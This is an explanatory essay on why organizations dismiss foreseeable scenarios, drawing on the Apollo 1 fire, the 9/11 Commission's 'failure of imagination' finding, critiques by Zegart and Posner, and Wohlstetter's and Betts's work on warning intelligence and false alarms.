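# Failures of imagination: why organizations dismiss scenarios they could have foreseen

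## What does "failure of imagination" mean?

"Failure of imagination" is an explanation that investigators and officials give when an event surprises an organization. It means that nobody there conceived of the event, or that somebody did and the organization did not take the idea seriously. People have applied the phrase to the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008.

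The two halves of that definition describe very different situations. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, no physicist had predicted a ray that would pass through solid matter and show the inside of a living body. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, repeatedly published warnings before the 2008 crisis that markets were mispricing risk, but most lenders and regulators carried on as they were.

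### Four steps at which a scenario can be lost

An organization must take four steps to get from a scenario to a response, and it can fail at any of them. Two of the examples below come from the Apollo fire. NASA's review board judged that an electrical arc in the wiring had most probably started the fire, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen and a lot of combustible material. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967) records the April 1967 hearings in which board members answered senators' questions.

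1. Someone has to conceive of the scenario. With X-rays, nobody did.
2. Decision-makers have to believe it possible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.
3. They have to rank it above rival concerns. George White, the Apollo program's director of reliability and quality, told the U.S. Senate that engineers had corrected the wiring faults they knew to be dangerous, but perhaps not every case of poor routing or missing protection.
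4. They have to act on it in time. Floyd Thompson, the board's chairman, told the U.S. Senate that NASA had planned an inspection for flammable material near possible ignition points, for a day or so after the capsule burned.

The Apollo examples fit only loosely, since nobody at NASA was weighing a written scenario of a fire on the ground. But they show that an organization can know about a hazard, and even have a procedure for it, without being protected by either.

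In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins discuss events that take people by surprise even though they had the information needed to anticipate them. They similarly divide the response to such a threat into stages, which they call recognition, prioritization and mobilization. Recognition covers the first two steps above, prioritization the third and mobilization the fourth. Separating the first two steps is useful because a planner who has never thought of an attack needs the idea, while one who has thought of it and found it absurd needs evidence or a more credible messenger. Bazerman and Watkins had less reason to separate them, because their definition excludes cases like X-rays, where the information did not exist.

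Explanations of why scenarios get lost often use three terms from psychology. Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of danger as normal, and so to respond late. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group's drive for agreement overriding its appraisal of the alternatives. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Normalcy bias and groupthink would mostly cause failures at the second and third steps. Hindsight bias affects the people who later decide which step failed.

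### Clarke's distinction

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote about experts who declare that some invention can never work. He separated their errors into two kinds and gave each a chapter.

In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's examples included Newcomb and the distinguished scientists who were still making fun of spaceflight years or decades after Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth had worked out its principles. Clarke considered this a moral failing more than an intellectual one, and he called it cowardice.

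A failure of imagination, in Clarke's sense, occurs when an expert handles all the available facts correctly but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. Clarke's chapter on it, abridged in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), begins with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope later let them do so. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists started the first chain reaction in Chicago. He had not allowed for a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start, as uranium fission turned out to do.

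In Clarke's account, ignorance alone is not a failure of imagination. He says nobody could blame Comte for not imagining the spectroscope. Comte's mistake was to claim that people could never learn what stars are made of.

Clarke judged this second kind of error "less blameworthy, and more interesting" than the first. He also thought it was rarer, according to the essayist Rao in *Good Forecasting Takes Strong Nerves*.

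The distinction needs adjusting to fit organizations. Clarke's experts made public denials, whereas a ministry or a company may never ask the question. "Nerve" also suggests a personal fault, but an organization can set a warning aside because of its budget, its procedures or a sensible doubt. Clarke's test of whether the facts were available at the time still applies. If they were, the failure was not one of imagination in his sense, even if the official report calls it that.

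### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase is usually traced to Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the Apollo 1 review board. In the story, a senator asks him what caused the fire, and he answers, "A failure of imagination." The Los Angeles Times' *40 years later, recalling the lessons of Apollo 1* (2007) reports that William Gerstenmaier, a senior NASA official, credited Borman with the phrase at a memorial ceremony, but that is a second-hand attribution four decades later. The personal blog post *A Failure of Imagination* (2008) prints the whole exchange, including the senator's name and a moving speech in which Borman spreads the blame over everyone who ever worked on Apollo. Its listed source is a page of quotations from *From the Earth to the Moon*, a 1998 HBO drama.

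Neither line of sources goes back to 1967. Borman's testimony to the U.S. Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences on 11 April that year is close in meaning to the famous words, but plainer. He told Senator Margaret Chase Smith that the astronauts had been very aware of the danger of fire in flight and had procedures for it, chiefly venting the cabin to the vacuum outside. But he said none of them had fully grasped the hazard of combining pure oxygen, widely scattered combustibles and a likely source of ignition, so nobody had classed the ground test as hazardous. He called this "the unfortunate trap through which we fell". When another senator suggested negligence, he replied, "I guess you could call it negligence", and added that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience testing in pure oxygen. He had appeared before a House committee the previous day, and he may have used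 the famous words there or elsewhere. Until someone produces a record from the time, the attribution is unproven, and the speech people quote is best treated as a scriptwriter's.

The testimony is more useful than the slogan because it shows how capable engineers could study a danger closely in one setting and miss it in another. Borman's crew had studied the risk of fire before the Gemini 7 flight of 1965 because they would be the first Americans to take off their spacesuits in orbit, and without suits they would lose their main protection against fire, depressurizing the cabin. On the launch pad, the capsule held oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, and the rising pressure of the fire held its inward-opening hatch shut. Thompson explained that NASA's criteria for a hazardous test concerned hypergolic fuels, which ignite on contact with each other, and the launch pad test did not meet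 them. NASA did classify tests of the same spacecraft in a vacuum chamber as hazardous, because of the risks of the chamber itself.

Other people involved described the same gap. Time reported that J. Leland Atwood, president of the contractor that built the capsule, said the idea of danger in such a test would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". When Senator Howard Cannon asked White whether he was in effect saying that nobody had envisioned a fire, White answered, "Not exactly that, although the end result turned out to be that, yes."

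By Clarke's test, the Apollo fire was not a failure of imagination, because the engineers knew about the oxygen, the combustibles and the wiring problems, and could have foreseen the danger using known physics. "Failure of nerve" does not fit well either, since nobody had reached the conclusion and then refused to accept it. Thompson described it as an error in judging how great the risk was. Apollo falls in a gap between Clarke's two categories, because the engineers knew all the facts but did not put them together. It is also the strongest case for keeping "failure of imagination" in its everyday sense.

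### Later official uses

The phrase is well known today mostly because of the 9/11 Commission, which named imagination as the most important failure behind the attacks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who describes that failure as the government's "inability to take seriously a threat that did not fit existing categories" and its inability to connect information scattered across institutions. He sees a similar challenge in artificial intelligence, where private companies hold the most important data and the technology is moving faster than government institutions.

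An official can only fail to take a threat seriously if someone has already thought of it. So the failure Buchanan describes happens at the second step or later, and fits well within Clarke's failure of nerve. Buchanan's other point, about scattered information, is closer to the Apollo case.

A House Intelligence Committee statement on the same review warns against repeating the failure of imagination. It says the next attack might involve cyberspace, the power grid, telecommunications, artificial intelligence, biological threats, economic coercion, or "capabilities we have not yet fully contemplated". Only the last of these calls for imagination in Clarke's sense, because the committee has evidently imagined the others already. If one of the others happens, the failure will have come at a later stage, after the threat was imagined.

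The committee's review also contains a more exact diagnosis of a different case. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. Analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already had access to information about him, and staff responsible for the watchlists had not searched all the databases available to them. President Obama said that the government had failed to integrate and understand intelligence it already held. That diagnosis directs reformers to how agencies handle existing intelligence, which "failure of imagination" would not have done.

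The best-known British use came out of the financial crisis. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy convened a forum to discuss her question, and in July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her its answer. They wrote that the failure to foresee the timing, extent and severity of the crisis and to head it off had many causes, but was principally a failure of "the collective imagination of many bright people".

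But their letter also acknowledged that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form or timing. It cited repeated warnings from the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, and mentioned one large bank that reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. In their account, people had missed the risk to the system as a whole. Each institution watched its own loans and instruments, and no single authority was responsible for the whole system. The letter therefore describes two different failures under one name. Lenders and regulators heard the general warnings and discounted them, which is a failure of nerve or of priorities. The failure to see how the parts of the system would bring each other down is closer to Apollo, because many people had the facts but few drew the conclusion.

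These are a few prominent uses, and nobody appears to have counted the rest. But in none of them did the surprise depend on something still undiscovered, as fission was in Rutherford's lifetime. Officials have mostly used "failure of imagination" for what Clarke called a failure of nerve, the less forgivable error. One plausible reason is that the term is kinder. A decision to ignore a memo can be traced to a person and a date, but a shortage of imagination, especially a collective one, is no particular person's fault.

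### Why the diagnosis matters

Remedies differ by step, so an organization that misjudges the step at which it lost a scenario will choose the wrong remedy. Brainstorming sessions, science-fiction writers and scenario workshops all serve the first step, and can help when nobody has combined the known facts. A physical test can also help. Before the Apollo fire, engineers mostly judged flammability by burning small samples of material in laboratories. Afterwards, the investigators built a full-scale mock-up of the cabin, arranged the contents as they had been and set it alight. It burned much as the real cabin had. Thompson thought the method a valuable addition to future programs, but he also said that the board would not have asked for it before the fire.

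Creativity exercises don't help an organization that has already imagined a scenario but ignored it. The 2008 blog post *A Failure of Imagination* describes a campus security chief who had written a plan for a lone gunman but could hardly get his university's leaders to consider reading it. The day after the Virginia Tech massacre of 2007, they read the same plan and put it into effect. The story is second-hand and doesn't name the university, so it proves little, but the pattern is easy to recognize. A creativity exercise there would have produced another unread plan. The security chief needed a reader who had the authority to act and a reason to do so that week.

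An investigator can therefore start by checking the organization's files to see whether anyone described the event beforehand, who read the description, and what they did next. A memo that matches the disaster shows that someone in the organization imagined it. The people who set the memo aside were not necessarily foolish, because a large organization also has many scenarios on file that never happened, and hindsight bias makes the one that did look far more obvious than the rest.

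## What did the 9/11 Commission find?

In July 2004 the ten members of the 9/11 Commission, five Republicans and five Democrats, published a unanimous report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of it is a history of al Qaeda and of the government's efforts against it. In the eleventh chapter, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the members concluded that there had been four kinds of failure, in imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

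The chapter lists the four kinds of failure without ranking them, but in the executive summary the 9/11 Commission wrote that "the most important failure was one of imagination". The chairman, Thomas Kean, used almost the same words when he presented the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*. He also made a somewhat different complaint, that "we did not grasp the magnitude" of a threat that had been gathering for a long time.

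### The four failures

The Commission mostly used "imagination" to mean how well leaders understood the danger. Presidents Clinton and Bush and their top advisers told the commissioners they knew Osama bin Laden was a threat. Given what the two administrations had done, the commissioners doubted that either had understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The government had spent orders of magnitude more effort on containing Serbia in the late 1990s than on al Qaeda.

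The Commission found failures in the policies leaders chose. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan, where al Qaeda had its bases, practically inconceivable. The United States warned the Taliban government four times between 1998 and the summer of 2001 that it would hold the regime responsible for bin Laden's attacks. In October 2000 al Qaeda killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS Cole, but neither president retaliated before September 2001.

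The government had inherited most of its capabilities from the Cold War. NORAD, the military command that guards North American airspace, watched for threats from abroad, and when its planners considered hijacked aircraft, they assumed the planes would come from overseas. The FBI had no good way to connect what its field agents knew to national priorities.

The management failures were in how agencies worked together. In December 1998 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and was nominally in charge of the other intelligence agencies, wrote in a memo that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources or people spared. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials believed they were already doing all they could, so they thought it was meant for the other agencies.

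The commissioners put imagination first partly because they thought it explained some of the other failures. A president who sees al Qaeda as a nuisance will find an invasion disproportionate, and nobody will plan anything between an invasion and a few cruise missiles. This argument is much stronger if "imagination" means a sense of how bad things could get than if it means thinking of the attack in the first place, because the same chapter lists many people who had thought of it.

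### Who had imagined it

In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner, probably to blow it up over Paris but possibly to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Early the next year, a conspirator in a plot to bomb American airliners told the Philippine police that he and his partner had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later, someone walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an explosives-laden aircraft into a U.S. city. The agencies could not corroborate either 1998 report.

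Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism policy at the White House, ran a paper exercise that same year. In his scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward a target in Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended with the problem unresolved. Three years later, authorization to shoot down hijacked airliners reached NORAD's air defense sector 28 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed.

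In August 1999, the FAA's intelligence office wrote a paper on the hijacking threat from bin Laden that listed suicide hijacking among a few principal scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely because they assumed that al Qaeda would hijack a plane to negotiate the release of prisoners, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", and a suicide hijacking would leave no chance to negotiate. They called it "an option of last resort".

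NORAD's planners came closest to anticipating one of the actual targets. For one exercise, they considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner flew in from overseas and crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it early on because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and they thought it was too unrealistic.

The commissioners concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". But these scenarios all differed from the actual attacks. Clarke's plane was a small jet carrying explosives, while the 9/11 hijackers used the fuel of large airliners. NORAD's airliner came from abroad, which would have given the military time to identify and intercept it. None of the scenarios in the chapter involved several teams hijacking domestic flights on the same morning.

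The FAA's assumption that hijackers would bargain also lasted. A CIA briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 described a plan to free prisoners by hijacking a plane. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), a study of the CIA and FBI before the attacks, discusses the CIA's briefing for President Bush on 6 August 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It notes that the briefing again mentioned hijacking as a way to free prisoners, and did not mention using planes as missiles. Analysts kept this idea of what hijackers wanted even though al Qaeda had already used suicide bombers in trucks and a boat.

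Officials also underestimated the scale of an attack. On 4 September 2001 Clarke, probably the most alarmed senior official in the government, sent Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, an angry note about delays at the Pentagon and the CIA. He asked her to picture the day after an attack that had left hundreds dead. The attacks a week later killed nearly 3,000 people.

### "Bureaucratizing" imagination

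The commissioners wrote that imagination "is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies", and recommended finding a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" its exercise. The government had several experts who could imagine aircraft as weapons, but the commissioners said that finding such an expert was not enough. An agency also needed a procedure to test such an idea and turn it into instructions for people who had never thought of it.

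The Commission believed that intelligence agencies already had a procedure for avoiding surprise attacks, which they had developed since the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. It summarized their methods as four tasks and described what agencies had failed to do on each to prepare for an attack using aircraft as weapons. Most of its criticism concerned the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit responsible for warning of terrorist attacks.

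1. **Imagine how an attack might happen.** The Center never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. In particular it did no "red team" analysis, in which people plan the attack from the enemy's point of view. The commissioners thought that a red team would soon have noticed the plotters' main difficulty, which was to find someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet.
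2. **Identify telltale signs.** The Center drew up no list of signs that someone was preparing such an attack. One obvious sign would have been a suspected terrorist training to fly large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator.
3. **Watch for the signs.** Since nobody had listed the signs, nobody told intelligence collectors to look for them. When evidence of flight training turned up in the summer of 2001, it had no effect on warning.
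4. **Build defenses.** Neither the intelligence agencies nor the aviation security experts examined how well the whole system would stand up to a suicide hijacking. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats. A broader examination could have led it to harden cockpit doors, expand its no-fly lists or train crews for a hijacker who did not want to negotiate.

The FBI's handling of Zacarias Moussaoui shows the combined effect of the missing steps. In August 2001 a Minnesota flight school reported him to the FBI. He had paid more than $6,000 in cash for training on a Boeing 747 simulator, had no pilot's license, and seemed unusually interested in the plane's doors, take-offs and landings. Local agents concluded that he was probably plotting with others to seize an aircraft, and arrested him on 16 August for immigration violations. FBI headquarters refused to seek a warrant to search his computer.

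Later that month, CIA officials briefed Tenet on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet told the Commission that he took no action because he considered it an FBI case. The FBI's acting director did not hear about Moussaoui until 11 September. An official with a list of signs from the second task could have compared that heading with it.

The commission concluded that the methods for detecting and warning of surprise attack "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The important exception it noted was that agencies had applied the methods to al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

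The Commission chose aircraft as its example because it knew how the attack had happened. Analysts in 1999 would have had to do the same work for truck bombs, boats, power plants and much else. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, or more. The commissioners acknowledged this usual problem of hindsight at the start of the chapter. But their example wasn't arbitrary, because a 1995 national intelligence estimate had already named civil aviation as a likely target, and suicide attacks with vehicles were by then a familiar method.

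A Brookings Institution analyst testified at a congressional hearing on the Commission's findings about imagination. The testimony, published as Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, supported more imagination but warned that creativity would not be enough. Good intelligence work also takes judgment, patrolling the streets and a sensible allocation of resources. The Commission's four tasks fit that advice quite well, since only the first calls for much creativity. The government addressed that task by creating red teams after the attacks.

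### Does the evidence support the headline?

The Commission's evidence can be sorted by the four steps at which an organization can fail: imagining a scenario, believing it possible, ranking it above competing concerns and acting on it.

Several agencies had conceived of a suicide attack by plane, though not of the 9/11 plot itself or of deaths on that scale. Most of them discounted the idea. The FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking was possible but unlikely, for a reason they wrote down and could have checked. NORAD's planners thought the version they had devised was unrealistic.

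The largest part of the evidence concerns the third step. In January 2001 Clarke wrote to Rice that the government needed to decide at the highest level whether al Qaeda was a "first order threat". In his note of 4 September he still asked, "Is al Qida a big deal?" A new national intelligence estimate could have forced a decision, because such estimates go to senior officials across the government and get attention in Congress. The last full estimate on terrorism was from 1995. A six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda.

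The agencies also failed at the fourth step, after their leaders had ranked the threat highly. The FBI formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but Zegart found that only 6 percent of its staff were working on counterterrorism when the attacks came. Tenet decided in late 2000 that the CIA needed better strategic analysis of al Qaeda, but the head of the new branch for this work did not start until 10 September 2001.

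The headline is misleading if it means that nobody had thought of planes as weapons. Its best defense is that officials had sorted the danger into the wrong categories. They associated hijacking with hostages and negotiation, and mass death with exotic weapons. For example, the Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999 took warnings of catastrophic terrorism to refer only to chemical, biological or nuclear attack, and played down even those. A hijacking that killed thousands fit neither category. This resembles the Apollo fire, where engineers had the facts but did not combine them. However, this explanation is an interpretation of the evidence, and the Commission did not put it this way.

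In his review essay *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Richard Falkenrath (2004), a former homeland security official in the Bush White House, praised the report's history but not its analysis. He objected that the discussion of the four failures neither explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks nor identified the officials responsible, and he thought the recommendations did not follow from the history. As a former official of that administration, he had a stake in making the first point, but the commissioners largely conceded it. They wrote that they could not know whether any step or series of steps would have defeated the plot. Clarke also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it immediately.

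### Zegart's organizational account

Zegart thinks the main cause was that American intelligence agencies could not adapt to the end of the Cold War. She attributes this to their structures, cultures and staff incentives. She also thinks most accounts of the attacks overstate the role of individual leaders.

Zegart's most useful evidence dates from before the attacks, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. Zegart traced what happened to each one and found that the government had successfully carried out 35 and done nothing on 268. The studies concentrated on much the same weaknesses that the Commission later found, including poor coordination between agencies, so officials had known about these problems for years before the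 attacks.

She also reconstructs 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI. The Commission lists ten. The best known begins in January 2000, when the CIA watched a meeting of al Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. The men flew to Bangkok and disappeared before the CIA's message asking for help arrived. Al-Mihdhar and a companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, flew on to Los Angeles and lived in San Diego under their own names. The CIA did not put them on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001.

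Zegart attributes each lapse to how the CIA worked. The agency organized its operations by place, so one office covered Malaysia and another covered Thailand, but nobody was responsible for the men as they moved between the two. Its officers had no habit of putting terrorists on watch lists, because they had not needed to during the Cold War. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that even the bin Laden unit had no duty to add names to the lists.

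The FBI then had 19 days to find the two men. An analyst was worried enough to phone the New York office before finishing the paperwork, but she marked the search "routine". The office gave the search to an agent who had just finished his first year and had never led an intelligence investigation. On the night of 11 September, another New York agent asked the bureau's information technology center to search public records for al-Mihdhar's name, and the center found his correct address within hours.

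Zegart argues that the CIA had already picked out this warning, in reply to the usual objection that warnings are only easy to pick out afterwards. Its officers thought the Kuala Lumpur meeting important enough to watch, and they sent regular updates to Tenet, the FBI director and the national security adviser. She writes that the signal "was found and then lost". This is a strong reply for the Kuala Lumpur case. She adds that the CIA missed all 11 of its opportunities, which she considers too poor a record to be bad luck. That argument is weaker, because people only looked for missed opportunities after the plot had succeeded, and they might not have compiled a list if the CIA had taken one of them and stopped the attacks.

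The effect of the lapses is also uncertain. The commissioners thought that putting the two men on a watch list would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda replaced operatives who could not get into the country. Following them might have achieved more, because al-Hazmi met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams in the months before the attacks.

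The Commission and Zegart draw different lessons from the millennium alert of December 1999, when the White House expected several attacks and senior officials met daily. The commissioners saw it as the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism. They gave much of the credit to shared information, because the arrests of plotters in Jordan and at the Canadian border were widely reported. Zegart points out that the alert played no part in the border arrest, which stopped a man planning to bomb Los Angeles airport. Diana Dean, a customs inspector, noticed that the driver was fidgeting. Nobody had told her to watch for terrorists, and she credited her training and experience.

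The Commission would accept much of Zegart's account as a description of management failures. Kean, who had called the attacks "above all" a failure of imagination, later endorsed her book on its publisher's page. They disagree mostly about which failure came first. Her account better explains the lost operatives and the ignored reforms. It is less helpful in explaining why the FAA expected hijackers to negotiate, because a better-organized agency could also have held that mistaken belief about the enemy.

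### Posner's dissent

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, rejected the Commission's diagnosis and the idea that reorganization would fix much. In his 2004 New York Times review, reprinted at length in the blog post *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he argued that the Commission's own narrative suggested it is "almost impossible" to take effective action against something that has never happened before, a conclusion he considered banal and disturbing.

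Posner argued that the obstacles were psychological and political. Terrorists had last hijacked an American airliner in 1986. A few months before the attacks, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency wrote that the country had solved the problem of aircraft hijacking and bombing so well that people had forgotten about it. Passengers and airlines would have resented the cost and delay of tighter security. Posner wrote that anyone who had demanded expensive measures against terrorists learning to fly airliners into buildings would have been "considered a candidate for commitment".

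Posner also disputed the Commission's view that nobody connected the scattered clues because nobody was in charge of intelligence. In a passage reprinted in Dynamist Blog's *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission*, he argues instead that there is too much information for any database or network of databases to hold and analyze, and that agencies have legitimate security reasons for limiting what they share. Congress nevertheless adopted many of the Commission's proposals in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Posner responded with a book the following year, arguing that the Commission and Congress had both exaggerated the benefits of central control. According to the blog post *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he concluded that the country had probably already reached the limits of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks.

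Posner is convincing about expensive public measures. A president who ordered airlines to rebuild their cockpit doors in 1999 would have had only a few uncorroborated reports to justify the order. The Commission conceded that a costly change to NORAD's defenses would also have been "a tough sell" before any suicide hijacking had taken place.

His argument does not cover the simple measures, though. The CIA did not need public support to put two names on a watch list, and a few analysts could have drawn up a list of warning signs without delaying passengers. Agencies can also prepare for attacks that have not happened before. Analysts had applied the Commission's warning methods to the danger of a nuclear or biological attack by Al Qaeda, even though it had never carried one out against the United States.

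## When is it reasonable to dismiss a frightening scenario?

Posner's defense of the officials who missed the 9/11 plot is part of a debate that began with Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, asked how Japan had surprised a government that was reading its diplomatic codes. Her answer is still the best starting point for defending people who dismissed a warning that came true.

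### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter called a clue that points to a real danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading information around it noise. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. American officials had plenty of signals in late 1941. The 9/11 Commission notes that by the end of November they knew a Japanese attack was coming, and thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Intercepted messages also showed Japanese interest in the ships at Hawaii, but Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in other ports too, so the messages from Honolulu did not stand out until after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

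The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to her book, was harder on the planners. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he says that they tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency they have not thought about seriously looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable without learning anything about the enemy, and then see no need to think about it seriously.

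Schelling also thought an attack on Pearl Harbor was less improbable than it looked. The attack was unlikely to succeed, but Japan was also unlikely to win any war with the United States. Once Japan had decided on war, the attack was not especially reckless. The fleet that the United States kept in Hawaii as a deterrent was also an excellent target.

Wohlstetter's account excuses an official who cannot tell a signal from a hundred others, but not one who sets a signal aside because it seems odd. Both kinds of official probably existed in 1941. Northridge's article *Pearl Harbor*, which the CIA later declassified, examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect intelligence officers' judgment. If officers underrated the Japanese, they created some of the noise themselves.

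### Why some failures are inevitable

Richard Betts, a political scientist who had briefly served on the National Security Council staff, took the defense further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that no reorganization can prevent all intelligence failures, because evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgments, and the reforms that follow each failure lapse. According to an E-International Relations essay on his theory, the reforms lapse because they take time and money and officials soon stop seeing a benefit.

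Many of the remedies also create new problems. If analysts assume the worst about every threat, officials can no longer tell the serious ones from the rest and become less sensitive to all of them. Betts still held this view after 9/11, writing that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." Few forecasters have been right so often, but he missed both world wars. Counting correct forecasts is a poor way to judge a forecaster when one kind of error does so much more harm than the other.

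Betts's claim that failures are inevitable excuses people who dismiss scenarios less than it seems to. He blamed major failures mostly on the psychology of leaders, who often heard correct estimates and rejected them. Even if some failures are bound to happen over several decades, someone may still be at fault for any particular one.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws two propositions from Betts: accurate signals are always in the system before a significant failure, and failures are inevitable. If the first is true, the kind of memo investigators often cite, one that matches the disaster, is not enough by itself to show that anyone was at fault, because accurate signals precede every significant failure.

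### Why most alarms are false

Even a warning that passes a good filter can be very unlikely to be real. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 warnings, exactly one of which is real, and its filter catches 90 percent of real warnings and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. The filter will flag about 100 false warnings and at most one real one, so a flagged warning has less than a 1 percent chance of being real.

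The filter will flag about 100 of the 9,999 false warnings, and it has a 90 percent chance of flagging the real one. That makes about 101 flagged warnings on average, of which fewer than 1 percent are real. The share is this small because the base rate is low, meaning that real warnings were rare to begin with. An official who judges any one flagged warning to be a false alarm will be right more than 99 times in 100. Richard Clarke's estimate that there were tens of thousands of al Qaeda warnings or more suggests that the example is not extreme.

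But the filter is also useful. A warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real before filtering and about a 1 in 112 chance if the filter flags it. If the agency put the flagged warnings through a second check that was equally accurate and independent, about two would remain, each with about a 45 percent chance of being real. The second check would also raise the risk of losing the real warning from 10 percent to 19 percent. Officials are therefore justified in refusing to evacuate a city over one flagged warning, but not in discarding all 101, because checking that many reports is manageable.

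Two offices that share a mistaken belief about the enemy are not independent, because they will reject the same real warning for the same reason. The FAA and the CIA both expected al Qaeda's hijackers to bargain, so the FAA might have gained little by asking the CIA for a second opinion.

Records of past false alarms can also mislead. Betts cites a paradox described by the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction looks wrong even though it worked. Grabo similarly writes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings often go unnoticed because it is rarely possible to prove that they averted a disaster. Some warnings that officials remember as false may have been correct, but they still damage the forecaster's credibility, as Israel's chief of staff found in 1973.

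### What a small probability justifies

The false-alarm calculation tells an official how likely a scenario is. Whether to prepare for it also depends on what is at stake and what can be done. A standard rule is to prepare if

yearly probability × loss × share of the loss averted > yearly cost.

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost £100 billion, the expected loss is £1 billion a year. Preparations that would avert 20 percent of the damage are worth up to £200 million a year. In any given year, there is a 99 percent chance that the disaster won't happen and the money will seem wasted.

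If the yearly probability is only 1 in 10,000, the same program is still worth £2 million a year. A low probability is therefore never enough by itself to justify dismissing a scenario. It lowers the amount worth spending, and officials then have to ask whether that amount can pay for anything useful. An official who says "that's very unlikely" has addressed only one of the four numbers in the rule.

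The rule does allow other reasons for doing nothing. The available measures might avert almost none of the loss, they might do harm that has to be added to their cost, or the money might avert more damage if spent on a different danger. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* raises this last objection to American defense policy, arguing that officials justify vast spending by pointing to worst cases, without considering how probable they are or what the defenses cost, and so take resources from likelier dangers. Considering only the size of a loss is the same mistake as considering only its probability.

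People who dismiss scenarios often point out, correctly, that an organization can imagine hundreds of them and cannot afford to prepare for each. But many measures help with more than one. A measure that would avert only 5 percent of the loss from the disaster above is worth £50 million a year. If it would do the same for ten disasters of that size and probability, it is worth £500 million a year. An organization with a long list of unlikely scenarios should therefore look first for measures that would help with many of them, such as spare capacity, reliable communications and people with the authority to act quickly.

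### When nobody knows the probability

The probability of an event that has never happened is usually a guess. Wohlstetter thought planners had to accept this: "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it."

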